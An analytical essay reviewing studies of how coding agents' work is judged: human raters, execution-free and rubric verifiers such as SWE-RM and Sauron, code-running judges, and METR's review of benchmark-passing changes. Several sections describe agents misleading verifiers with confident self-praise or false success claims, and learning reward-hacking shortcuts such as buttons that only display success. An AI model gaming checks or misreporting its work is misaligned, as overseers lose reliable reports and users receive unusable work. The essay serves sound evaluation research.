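Some differences between programs have no right answer, so no test can settle them. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied four such differences: how heavily the code is commented, how far it is split into separate functions (modularity), how readable it is, and how much time and memory it needs (complexity). They first surveyed 25 software engineers, who confirmed that all four matter at work.

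The researchers then assembled 2,944 pairs of short Python programs, with both programs in a pair solving the same problem. For the pairs on commenting and modularity, they took existing code, had a language model write the opposite version and reviewed the results by hand. In the other pairs, people had written both programs. The raters were 73 experts with computer science degrees who had made no mistakes on an eight-pair qualifying test. Three experts rated each pair. They read both programs and a note on how the two differed, then rated which they would choose in their daily work on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option.

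Two experts who rated the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, with the smallest gap on readability (1.49) and the largest on commenting (1.93). If both had picked numbers from the scale at random, they would have differed by 1.94 on average, so one expert's rating on commenting is almost useless for predicting what another will prefer.

The paper also reports how far five language models' ratings were from the average of the three experts' ratings, which is an easier test than comparing the experts with each other. If the experts answer 0, 2 and 4, they differ from each other by 2.67 on average, while a model that answers 2 has a distance of zero. Comparing each expert with the average of the other two would be fairer, and would put the human figure somewhere between 1.3 and 1.74. Qwen3-Coder-30B, at 1.25, was about level with that, and GPT-5 mini, at 1.85, was worse. Yet GPT-5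 mini's spread of ratings across the whole collection was the most like the experts', so a model can match the experts' overall spread fairly well and still get individual cases wrong.

When experts had only a slight preference, Mokhova and colleagues asked for written reasons, and they worried that some raters would get a chatbot to write them. They first ran a trial in which four experts each explained two choices. The researchers read these explanations and compared them with answers from ChatGPT and Gemini using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. They also looked for signs of mechanical rating, such as scores that hardly varied, regular switching between left and right, or repeated sequences. They ultimately collected reasons from 26 experts covering 514 items. These checks would catch a rater who pasted in a chatbot's answer, but probably not one who reworded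 it.

The study supports reading the code to judge comments and modularity, which a running program doesn't reveal. Raters can assess complexity, though, by timing the program. In one pair, GPT-5 mini strongly preferred a bubble sort, normally a slow method, on the grounds that the competing merge sort was badly written. One expert slightly preferred the merge sort because that method is faster on long lists. Running both programs on a long list could have settled much of the disagreement.

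These experts had no common standard for a reward model to learn, which is a deeper problem for training. If a company averages their votes, it trains its agent towards a style that many of them dislike. It would do better to ask each customer how many comments they want.

### Verifiers that read without running

Supporters of rating from the record can also point to execution-free verifiers, which score an agent's work without running it. The verifier by Pan and colleagues is a language model that receives the problem description, the agent's commands and their outputs in order, and the agent's edits. It then answers whether the agent solved the problem, using one special token for yes and another for no.

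The score comes from how likely the model finds each answer. If l_yes and l_no are the logarithms of the two probabilities, then

r = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

The score lies between 0 and 1. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, with the rest going to irrelevant tokens, the score is 0.75.

To use the verifier, developers run the agent several times on the same task, score each attempt with the verifier and keep the highest-scoring one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, Pan and colleagues' agent solved 20.6% with a single attempt, 29.8% when the verifier chose among eight attempts and 32.0% when it chose among sixteen. At least one of the sixteen attempts was right on 42.8% of the problems, so the verifier achieved about half of the gain possible from picking a correct attempt whenever there was one.

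The verifier was trained on test results, so this doesn't show that reading alone is enough. Pan and colleagues ran the test suite on every training attempt and used the result to label the attempt a success or a failure. The training set had 1,318 of each. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained a similar verifier on correct and incorrect attempts from environments with tests, and Shum and colleagues also took their labels from tests. In each case, the developers ran the code thousands of times so that the verifier could rate attempts without running it.

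The success of these verifiers shows only that traces contain clues to correctness that a model can learn when given the right answers. But when a human rater reads traces, her opinion is the label. If she believes a false claim of success, the reward model learns to score such traces highly, and no test result corrects it. To find out whether human reading suffices, researchers would have to train one verifier on readers' labels and another on test results for the same traces, then compare them on new problems.

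The source of the labels also weakens the argument about cost, because developers still have to build environments to train the verifier. They can then apply it to projects without environments, which is a real saving, but they can't easily measure its accuracy there.

### The pull of the agent's own words

Jain and colleagues compared reading an agent's work with running it. To run it, they trained an agent to write ten new tests for each problem and combined these with the project's existing tests. To read it, they used their execution-free verifier. Their coding agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. With up to 26 attempts to choose from, the tests raised this to 43.7% and the verifier to 42.8% before both stopped improving. A perfect selector would have reached 64.4%.

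The two methods failed for different reasons. On most problems, fewer than a fifth of the new tests could distinguish the best-ranked correct solution from the best-ranked incorrect one, so many attempts tied. On a few problems, up to a tenth of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed incorrect solutions and failed correct ones.

Jain and colleagues argue that the verifier relied on the agent's stated thoughts. They trained several versions of it with different parts of the input withheld. A version given only the final edits, or patch, selected a correct solution on 37.6% of problems, compared with 42.8% with the full input. Because the patch determines whether the solution works, they conclude that the verifier relied heavily on other features of the trace.

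That doesn't quite follow, because the trace also contains the results of the agent's commands, and a failed test is good evidence that the patch is wrong. Another version, apparently given the trace without the agent's thoughts, reached 41.4%. If so, removing the thoughts accounts for only 1.4 of the 5.2 points, although the verifier's accuracy on single attempts fell further, from 71.8% to 68.8%.

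Jain and colleagues' second piece of evidence is the verifier's attention, the weights a language model gives to different parts of its input when it produces a token. They took a wrong solution that the verifier had accepted and searched for the passages with the highest average attention when the verifier produced "yes". In the top two, the agent praised its own work. One began "Great! The fix works", and the other listed achievements that included handling edge cases. This is what one would expect if confident language had misled the verifier, but high attention doesn't prove that a passage changed the answer. Deleting the self-praise and scoring the trace again would be a better test.

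Even with these doubts, the objection is serious for human raters. The agent's remarks are the easiest part of a trace to read, so a tired rater is tempted to rely on them. A judge that can search the end state as well as the trace has less need to do so.

As a remedy, Jain and colleagues propose using both methods. They keep only the attempts that the verifier ranks highest and score each by adding the number of new tests it passes to its verifier score. An attempt must also do as well as any of the others on the project's existing tests. Suppose three attempts remain. The first passes nine new tests and has a verifier score of 0.3, the second passes nine and has 0.8, and the third passes eight and has 0.95. The second wins with 9.8. Because the verifier's score is below 1, it can break a tie but can't outweigh a test. This combination solved 51.0% of the problems, about seven points more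 than the tests alone and eight more than the verifier alone. Without the initial filter by verifier rank, it solved 49.8%.

### SWE-RM and reinforcement learning

Shum and colleagues replied in December 2025 with SWE-RM, a stronger execution-free verifier. They argue that how well a verifier picks the best of several attempts is too narrow a measure of its quality. Two verifiers they built were almost equally good at this, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. But when they used each as the reward in reinforcement learning, one agent improved steadily, while training with the other verifier became unstable and collapsed.

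Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but in reinforcement learning the scores of all the attempts influence the agent. Shum and colleagues therefore also measured AUC and calibration. AUC is the chance that the verifier scores a random correct attempt above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their two verifiers differed by 0.095 in AUC. Calibration is how well the scores match actual success rates. If only 60% of the attempts that score around 0.9 are correct, the verifier is overconfident by 0.3 in that range. The average gap between score and success rate was about three times as large for the verifier that failed in training.

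SWE-RM was trained on far more data than Pan and colleagues' verifier and can read traces of up to 256,000 tokens. In one experiment, raising the limit from 32,000 tokens to 256,000 increased the share of problems solved by choosing among 32 attempts from 67.4% to 74.4%. The agent Qwen3-Coder-Max solves 67.0% of problems in one try. When the final SWE-RM chose among its attempts, the figure was 74.6%, compared with 65.4% for Pan and colleagues' verifier and 67.6% for the best of the methods that write and run new tests. SWE-RM's calibration gap was 0.047, against 0.283 for the older verifier. Its AUC was only slightly better, at 0.768 against 0.752, so when it compares a right attempt with a wrong one, it still ranks the wrong one higher nearly a quarter of the time.

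For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM's score with test results. An attempt that passes the tests gets a reward of 1 plus the score, one that fails gets the score alone, and one that the agent never finishes gets the score minus 0.5. A failing attempt can't get a higher reward than a passing one, but two failing attempts can get different rewards. The agent trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. An agent trained on SWE-RM's score alone improved faster at first but finished lower than the one trained on the combination. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks.

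| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

This is good evidence that a well-trained reader can replace tests during reinforcement learning with little loss, and that using both is better still. It also shows how badly training can go with a worse reader. It doesn't settle Jain and colleagues' objection, because SWE-RM could be swayed by confident remarks and still be right often enough for training to work. SWE-RM also learned from the kind of tests that Shum and colleagues criticize as too specific or irrelevant. Some of the errors in those tests may cancel out with enough examples, but a model can't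 learn from tests about faults that the tests consistently miss.

Wu and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning from the record. Tests decide whether an attempt passes, and the model being trained then compares pairs of its own attempts that had the same result, using the exact commands and shortened outputs. For failed attempts, it picks the one that made more useful progress. Its choices become small bonuses and penalties that never lift a failure above a success. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 32.1% to 34.7% and a 32-billion-parameter model from 34.4% to 35.5%, though the second gain is smaller than the variation between evaluation runs. Random bonuses of the same size didn't reproduce the improvements, so the comparisons carried information. But the model could also see the correct patch when it compared the attempts, and a person rating an unfamiliar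 trace usually can't.

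## The case for letting programs inspect the work

A rater with ten minutes usually has to choose between reading the trace and running the result. A program can do both for every attempt. It can search a long trace, open the files, start the application and compare what it finds with what the agent reported. It doesn't tire, and it can log everything it checked. Unlike the execution-free verifiers in the previous section, which score a saved record, these programs gather evidence themselves.

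Programs are also far cheaper than people. In *CoSQA+*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a program to judge whether short pieces of code did what a search query described. It labeled 412,080 pairs of queries and code for about $257. Python experts needed 8 minutes per pair without tests, and 34 minutes when they wrote and ran tests. At 34 minutes per pair, experts would have needed about 234,000 hours to label the whole collection.

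When a program inspects the work, people still write the criteria, because someone has to decide what good work is, and they audit a sample of the program's verdicts. This arrangement can fail if the program applies the criteria wrongly or if the criteria leave out something that matters.

### How Sauron reaches a verdict

Sanayei and colleagues built Sauron, a verifier that marks an agent's work against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. In one of their examples, a user asks a personal-assistant agent to track her February spending and update a report on her house fund. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. The rubric has 30 criteria. One requires the stored savings goal to be $20,000, another requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data, and a third requires the agent to have consulted the Chase bank account before it reported the total.

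First, a small language model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence. It also writes a short summary of the session, which can guide the search but can't count as evidence.

For each group, a stronger model, called the investigator, then searches the trace and the end state. It never receives either in full. Each query returns a limited amount, such as the first 6,000 characters of one event, and the investigator decides what to look up next. For the Amazon criterion, it finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data the agent had retrieved.

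The investigator must write each finding as a claim and cite the exact place that supports it. A separate component fetches the content from that place and checks the claim. If the claim is an exact value, such as the $20,000 goal, ordinary code compares it with the source. If the claim requires interpretation, another model call receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence it. In this example, a claim that the agent emailed the report fails because the cited source doesn't exist.

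Finally, the investigator proposes a verdict, and Sauron accepts it only if verified claims support the verdict. The Amazon criterion fails because the two totals differ. Sauron stores each verdict with a "receipt" that lists the claims and their sources, which a human auditor can trace. If the search budget runs out before there is enough evidence to judge a criterion, Sauron marks it as unmet and records that evidence was missing.

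### What each verifier could see

Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with four other verifiers on 100 sessions of a personal-assistant agent, with 2,586 criteria in total. People had judged about 30% of the criteria to be unmet. All five used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could read the agent's final message.

| Verifier | End state | Trace | F1 | Unmet criteria wrongly passed | Met criteria wrongly failed |
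|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | No | No | 0.65 | 131 | 557 |
| Archipelago | Yes | No | 0.92 | 60 | 64 |
| Gandalf | Yes | No | 0.92 | 43 | 78 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 0.52 | 111 | 1,093 |
| Sauron | Yes | Yes | 0.96 | 21 | 44 |

F1 measures how well a verifier finds unmet criteria. It combines precision, the share of criteria the verifier marked as unmet that really were unmet, with recall, the share of all unmet criteria that the verifier marked as unmet.

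F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Autorubric, which read only the agent's final message, detected unmet criteria with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83, for an F1 score of 0.65. Most of its mistakes were failing work that the agent had done properly. But it also passed about 17% of the unmet criteria, compared with about 3% for Sauron. These errors are more dangerous in training because they reward an agent for work it didn't do.

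Agent-as-a-Judge shows that giving a judge access to the work isn't enough to make its grades accurate. It could inspect both the end state and the trace, but it scored only 0.52. A program that failed every criterion without inspecting anything would score about 0.46. Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed sequence of steps designed for judging generated code, so it probably missed much of the evidence in these very different tasks.

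The verifiers differ in design as well as in access, so the table can't show how much the trace itself contributes. In a better test, the researchers removed only the trace from Sauron, and F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.81 on a smaller set of 860 decisions. This drop probably overstates the trace's value in ordinary sessions, because 354 of the decisions came from a test with deliberately planted faults, many of which only the trace could reveal.

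Other parts of the design mattered less. Turning off the checks on the investigator's claims lowered F1 by 0.03 and the cost by 40%. Giving the investigator the entire trace, instead of making it search, raised F1 by 0.01 but tripled the cost. So searching mainly saves money, and checking claims accounts for a fairly small part of the system's accuracy, even though it gives the system much of its appeal.

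### The people behind the 2,586 labels

Human raters who inspected everything set the standard for all these scores. Two annotators independently judged each criterion with access to the request, the trace, the final message, the files and the state of the environment before and after. They agreed on 95% of the criteria, and a senior annotator settled the rest.

Sauron disagreed with the final labels on 65 criteria, so it matched them 97.5% of the time. If the senior annotator sided with one of the two annotators in each dispute, the average annotator also matched about 97.5% of the final labels. The annotators had an advantage because their judgments helped determine those labels. Sauron seems about as reliable on this kind of task as one careful person with full access. The study can't show that Sauron is better than people, because it uses people's labels as the right answers.

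The researchers reviewed all 65 disagreements. All but three were about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. Sauron usually applied the criteria more strictly. For example, it failed a report that gave a billing date as May 22 because the criterion said May 22, 2026. Clearer criteria would prevent many such disagreements, which is a reason to spend people's time on writing criteria.

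Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells human ratings and so has a commercial interest in showing that its labels are reliable and that its verifier can reproduce them. The sessions also came from an internal collection and a single agent, Opus 4.8.

### Planted faults and real ones

An agent in training may learn to mislead its verifier, so Sanayei and colleagues also tested what happens when the record is faulty. They planted faults in other sessions from the same collection. In some they deleted the record of a successful action, in others they added a false claim to the final message, and in others they changed a saved value so that it no longer matched the agent's report. They paired each of the 637 faulty versions with a clean version from the same session.

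Sauron gave the right verdict on 97% of the faulty versions and the wrong one on 2% of the clean ones. Gandalf, which normally has no trace, was right on 52% of the faulty versions and wrong on 43% of the clean ones, little better than guessing. With the full trace, it improved to 74% and 7%. On the ordinary sessions, however, Gandalf had reached an F1 of 0.90 even on criteria about the agent's process. This may be because the agent's messages there were mostly true, so a verifier could rely on them and still be right. Relying on those messages is a poor basis for training, since the agent can change what it writes.

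The 97% comes from fairly easy tests, though. The researchers chose the faults, and each test had a single criterion aimed at the planted fault, so Sauron only had to check for that fault. It also did worse when the fault was an action in the wrong order.

Real errors are harder to find. TRAIL is a collection of recorded traces in which annotators have marked the agents' mistakes. On its 31 coding traces, Sauron found 43% of the marked locations, and it got both the location and the type of error right for only 10%. On 117 traces from general-assistant tasks, the figures were 73% and 44%. TRAIL provides no end states, so Sauron had less evidence, but it still did better than the two verifiers it was compared with. Even so, the results suggest that a verifier is much better at checking a specific criterion than at reading a coding session and finding whatever went wrong.

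### Judges that can run code

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested whether running code helps a judge choose between two programs. For each of 310 competition problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, they paired the supplied correct solution with an incorrect one by GPT-4.

Judges that only read the solutions preferred the correct one in 26% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The researchers then added a procedure in which a language model first decides whether a tool would help. If so, a code interpreter examines each solution separately. It can write and run extra tests, and the judge receives its conclusion before choosing. With this procedure, the judges picked the correct solution in about 71% of pairs.

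The gain of 29 to 45 points may overstate the benefit of running the code, because the choice of wrong answers may have biased the judges. The judges were GPT models and GPT-4 had written all the wrong answers, so the judges may have favored a familiar style. If so, part of the gain came from correcting that bias. Compared with a coin flip, the gain is about 21 points. A fairer test would use correct and incorrect solutions from the same model.

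Adding the code interpreter lowered accuracy by up to 9 points on easy coding problems, where the better judges were already right more than 97% of the time. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the interpreter's own mistakes added noise. On a set of hard school-level maths problems, the judges with tools reached only about 56% accuracy. Giving GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without the step-by-step procedure didn't noticeably improve its judgments. These models are old, and newer ones probably need less guidance, but the poor result for Agent-as-a-Judge in 2026 suggests that procedure still matters.

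The study also makes one comparison with people, on factual writing rather than code. The researchers planted one to three errors in one of two long answers and asked which answer was better. Three annotators chose correctly 76.8% of the time when they didn't declare a tie. A GPT-4o judge that checked the facts on the web reached about 80%.

### People without tests against a program with them

Gong and colleagues compared people with a program at judging whether code matches a query. The program first sorts each pair of query and code into a clear match, a clear mismatch or unclear. For the unclear pairs, about a third of the total, it writes a small test program, runs it in a sandbox, repairs it if it crashes, and then decides.

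One query asked for Python code that checks whether a folder exists and creates it if not. The candidate function looked plausible, but when tested on a folder inside another folder, it created only the outer one. A careful reader could spot this by tracing the loop, though the failed test made it obvious.

On 1,000 pairs, the program was right 93.9% of the time. Human annotators who didn't run tests were right 89.1% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3, the language model behind the program, was right 88.3% of the time when it only read the code.

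The comparison changes both who rates the code and whether they can test it, because the people only read it and the program could run tests. The right answers came from three experienced Python developers who wrote and ran tests before they voted, which naturally favors a program that also runs tests. The result may therefore reflect the testing more than who does it. The developers' agreement with one another was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.60 for the people who didn't run tests, which supports having raters run code. The comparison does show that a cheap program with tests can beat a person without them, and most companies would find it hard to pay for 34 minutes per item.

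The researchers also removed parts of the program to see which ones mattered. When the program wrote tests but never ran them, its accuracy was 85.2%. Running the tests raised this only to 85.4%, because so many crashed for reasons such as a missing library. Letting the program repair its tests raised accuracy to 93.9%. A test run can easily fail because the test itself is broken, and a verifier that can't distinguish this from a fault in the code being tested gains almost nothing from running code.

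The jobs were also very small, with the average piece of code only 378 characters long. The program was less accurate in other languages, at 84.9% for PHP, 81.9% for Go and 80.0% for Java.

### Whole applications from real requests

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) covers much larger products. The researchers rebuilt 129 tasks from real users' sessions with coding agents, including the files and software each user started with, and had new agents attempt them. The agents' products range from scripts to complete web applications.

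Their rubric has 11 dimensions, each with a score of 0, 1 or 2. Seven rely on the source code:

- whether the agent implemented the requirements
- readability
- robustness
- use of time and memory
- cost of repair
- architecture
- useful extra features

The other four need evidence from the running program: whether the code runs, whether its data is genuine, whether the interface works, and whether it presents information clearly. These four make up 40% of the total score. One program operates the application and collects outputs and screenshots, and a judge then scores this evidence. The whole process runs three times, and the scores are averaged.

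Shi and colleagues had people score 56 products to find out how good the judge was. Two annotators with at least two years of development experience scored every dimension independently and gave reasons. A third then read their scores and reasons, inspected the product, and set the final score.

The judge agreed with the final human scores on whether a product deserved a zero on a given dimension 93.0% of the time, nearly the same as the two annotators' average of 92.9%. Shi and colleagues take this as support for replacing some human scoring. But high agreement is easy to reach when most products get similar scores. If people give 90% of products the top score, a judge that gives every product the top score will agree with them 90% of the time without distinguishing between products at all.

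Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the example, both agreements are 0.9, so κ is 0. On the exact scores in *Trace2Eval*, the judge's weighted average κ with the final human scores was 0.17, while the annotators' was 0.54. The third annotator had seen the other two annotators' scores, which probably raised the annotators' κ. A fairer comparison is between the other two annotators' κ with each other, which averaged 0.34, and the judge's κ with each of them, which averaged 0.14. The table gives the same comparison for the four dimensions that need a running program and for two that rely on the source code.

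| Dimension | Annotators with each other (κ) | Judge with annotators (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Data is genuine | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Interface works | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Information is clear | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Requirements implemented | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Architecture | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The judge came close to the annotators on genuine data, clear information and architecture. It did much worse on whether the code runs and whether the interface works, even though it had evidence from the running program. Shi and colleagues had revised the judge's instructions over several rounds to match the human scores. They appear to have measured agreement on the same products they used for those revisions, so the judge might do worse on new ones. They conclude that human review remains important for judgments that depend on context.

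A difference in the questions seems to explain why these results are so far from Sauron's 97.5%. Sauron checked whether a report contained a certain number or whether one action came before another. The judge in *Trace2Eval* chose between a 1 and a 2 for the quality of an interface. Programs seem to match people well on factual checks but poorly on judgments of quality, where people also disagree more with each other.

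### Work that passes and still isn't wanted

Automatic tests avoid vague scores, but they cover only what their writers thought of. In one *Trace2Eval* task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro built a workflow-management application with working server functions but only a placeholder for the user interface. Tests of the individual functions could have passed even though nobody could have used the application.

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or send back. METR had four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes as if they were real submissions. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. The main analysis used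 changes that had already passed the benchmark's tests.

METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a good change can easily fail a single review. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34%, for example, into an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores on average. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

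Maintainers rejected some changes for code quality, such as wordy code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. They said others broke other code or didn't fix the original problem, faults the tests should ideally have caught.

The maintainers' decisions are not fully reliable, however. METR had to restore old versions of the projects, so the maintainers didn't have the automatic tests and style checks they normally use. They knew only that each change had passed an automatic grader. Some of the bugs they reported may not have been real, and nobody seems to have run the code to check. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and better models may well have narrowed the gap.

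The study is nonetheless stronger than METR's earlier comparison of the same kind, in which METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The original human solutions in that comparison were much larger, though, averaging more than 500 lines compared with about 17 in the newer study. Small changes leave less room for poor design, so the gap between passing tests and being acceptable could be wider on larger ones.

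Tests can also reject valid work when they are too specific, as Shum and colleagues noted. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes this to the way the tests were written, which was to check one particular change. Such rejections seemed to be rare in METR's study. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change wrongly rejected on only one problem. But people had already screened SWE-bench Verified to remove such tests, so wrongful rejections may be more common in other collections.

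### Learning to satisfy the checker

The difference between work that passes a check and work that is acceptable matters more once an agent trains on the verdicts. Suppose a verifier passes an application whenever every button responds. An agent might learn to build working buttons, but it might also learn to build buttons that only show a success message. Both get the same reward, and the fake buttons take less work, so they can become common during training even if they were rare at the start.

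Sanayei and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents trained on rubric verdicts earned higher rewards without getting better at the task. Checking the end state and the trace makes such unearned rewards harder to get, because a false claim is no longer enough. But agents write much of the end state and the trace, and the researchers acknowledge that text written to sway a verifier could still mislead Sauron. They have not yet used Sauron as a reward in training, so its good results come from agents that had no chance to adapt to it.

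An experiment in *Trace2Eval* shows why the same judge shouldn't both guide an agent and measure its progress. Shi and colleagues turned the judge's criticisms into instructions, had the agents revise their work, and scored it again with the same rubric. Across 19 combinations of models and agent software, scores rose by an average of 10 points. Agents that got a second attempt without the criticisms improved less. Some of the improvement was clearly real, since the researchers confirmed in a browser that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's workflow application had gained working pages and forms. But an agent given a judge's criticisms will tend to score higher with that judge even if some of its changes don't help users. It would have been better to measure whether people who hadn't seen the rubric preferred the revised versions to the originals.

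### Combining tests, criteria and human audits

Supporters of letting programs inspect the work reasonably reply that nobody has to rely on one kind of check. Tests can check whether the code behaves correctly on known cases. A verifier with a rubric can then look for problems the tests miss, such as a placeholder interface or a claim that the trace contradicts. People can audit the results and turn each new kind of mistake into another test or criterion. Findeis and colleagues likewise recommend using judges to complement human judgment, and METR treats benchmarks as one piece of evidence about an agent's usefulness.

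This works well for factual errors. If maintainers find that a change breaks another feature, someone can write a test for that feature. It works less well for code quality, one of the common complaints in METR's study. On code quality, the judge in *Trace2Eval* agreed with the annotators at an average κ of only 0.07, and the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.17. Like the experts in Mokhova and colleagues' study, the annotators had little common standard that a program could apply, though a project can help by writing its conventions into a rubric.

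An audit can be small if the verdicts are mostly right. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen acceptances and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all acceptances are wrong. At 34 minutes each, the 300 checks would take 170 hours. To be equally confident that fewer than one in a thousand are wrong, they would need to check about 3,000 and find no mistakes. The estimate applies only to the agent that produced the sample, so the company has to repeat the audit as training changes the agent and the mistakes it makes.

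How auditors work matters as much as how many verdicts they check. Sauron's receipts let a person confirm a verdict quickly, but they contain only the evidence that Sauron looked for, so an auditor who just follows the receipt will probably miss whatever Sauron missed. Gong and colleagues had a second program check the first one's labels, and it agreed closely with human experts, but both programs used DeepSeek-V3 and may share blind spots. At least some auditors should therefore start with the user's request and the running program, and look at the verifier's verdict only after reaching their own.

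## How often raters run the work in practice

There seems to be no public figure for how often paid raters run the code they judge. None of the guidelines, vendor pages, research papers and press reports discussed below includes one. Outsiders can't easily work it out either, because as of 2026, according to Lambert in *Preference Data*, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

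The remaining evidence is indirect: the instructions raters receive, the tools they work with, what they report about time and pay, and a few published logs. Using one kind of evidence as a substitute for another can mislead. A rater may ignore an instruction to run the code or run it without being asked, and having a sandbox doesn't prove that she used it.

### What the instructions ask

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, is perhaps the most detailed public account of paid code rating. It covers 40,476 comparisons of chatbot replies, 8,857 of them about code. Scale AI recruited the code raters and required work experience in software engineering. Three to five raters judged each pair on a six-step scale and explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could also say that neither reply was valid.

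Under the guidelines, raters mark correctness, clarity and other qualities separately. For code, they also consider whether it has enough comments and follows an established style. They may search the web to confirm facts but may not use chatbots. The guidelines don't mention running the code, so a rater could run it on their own computer or give the reply full marks for correctness after only reading it.

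Running the code would often have been easy. Each conversation had to be self-contained, and the average reply to a coding request was only 2,101 characters long, including the explanation. About 38% of the code comparisons involved Python, which most programmers can run in seconds. But the collection covers 14 programming languages, and someone rating a database query would first have to make up tables for it to search.

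The raters' written reasons don't show whether they ran the code or only read it. Wang and colleagues searched the reasons for common words and found terms related to correctness, such as "incorrect" or "missing", in 55.1% of those about code, but a rater could use these words in either case. Words about length and detail appeared in 38.0% of the reasons for code, compared with 31.3% for general requests, and the researchers think the instruction about comments explains the difference. If they're right, raters look for what the instructions mention, and an instruction to run the code would probably have had some effect too.

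Mercor, a company that hires contractors to produce training data, publishes templates for its customers. Its *Example RLHF guidelines* tell raters to rank outputs by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and to explain any trade-offs. They don't mention running code. *Writing great instructions*, a companion guide, lists a "coding standard" as something customers can add to their style guide, and its suggested marking criteria are for "non-coding tasks". Both documents are meant to suit any subject, so customers who only fill in the template won't have a rule about running code, though those with coding projects may well add one.

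OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* concern a different job, in which programmers judged whether benchmark problems were fair. The programmers read each problem, the original solution and its tests. OpenAI asked them to study the tests carefully but not to run them. They had to write at least 100 characters about how clear the problem was, citing particular files or lines where relevant, and rate their overall confidence from 1 to 5. A reference to a particular line is decent evidence that someone read the code, and the confidence score lets programmers report when they are unsure.

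Two sets of unverified notes suggest that more recent projects are similar. They describe work in 2026 for Handshake AI, a platform that pays specialists to rate models' answers. According to *Project Ohm Handshake Ai Overview* (2026), raters in fields that include coding read two answers, score each on six dimensions, compare them and justify their preference. In *Project Watt Handshake Ai Extraction*, raters give six scores to each of six answers and justify every score in a sentence or two, so they write 36 short justifications per task before ranking the answers.

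Project Watt's notes also warn that anyone who claims a task outside her field will lose her place on the project. Google's contractors reportedly got nearly the opposite instruction in 2024. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a TechCrunch report, based on internal guidance, about contractors who rated the Gemini chatbot's answers for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. The old rule told them to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Under the new one, they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and had to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't.

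Google's spokesperson didn't deny the new wording and defended it, saying that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings help Google measure its systems but don't directly affect its algorithms. So Google may not have used these ratings to train Gemini, and it may have changed the rule since. But a rater who can't read code is unlikely to install its libraries and test it, and her note that she can't read it will help only if someone sees the note before averaging the scores.

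The public instructions let raters decide whether to run the code, but they are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Lambert describes the instructions in real contracts as detailed documents, full of special cases, which the buyer and the vendor agree on before work starts. Some of those may well require raters to run the code.

### What the tools allow

Public voting sites such as BigCodeArena run the programs for the voter. Companies that sell ratings reveal less about their tools, and their web pages are evidence only of what they offer. For example, Revelo's *Pairwise DPO & RLHF Datasets* offers code comparisons that cover correctness, edge cases, naming, readability and the quality of tests. Raters can judge naming by reading the code but would judge edge cases better by running it, and the list doesn't show whether they run it.

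Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises some work that raters can do by reading and some that must involve running an agent. Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance* lists choosing the correct one of two responses as a common task for programmers. Its *Shape the Next Generation of Autonomous AI* describes a project in which contractors write rubrics, debug agents' traces and stress-test an agent, and Outlier wants people who have built software for live environments with no mocks. Stress-testing an agent requires operating it, but the page doesn't specify how much of the agent's finished work the contractors open.

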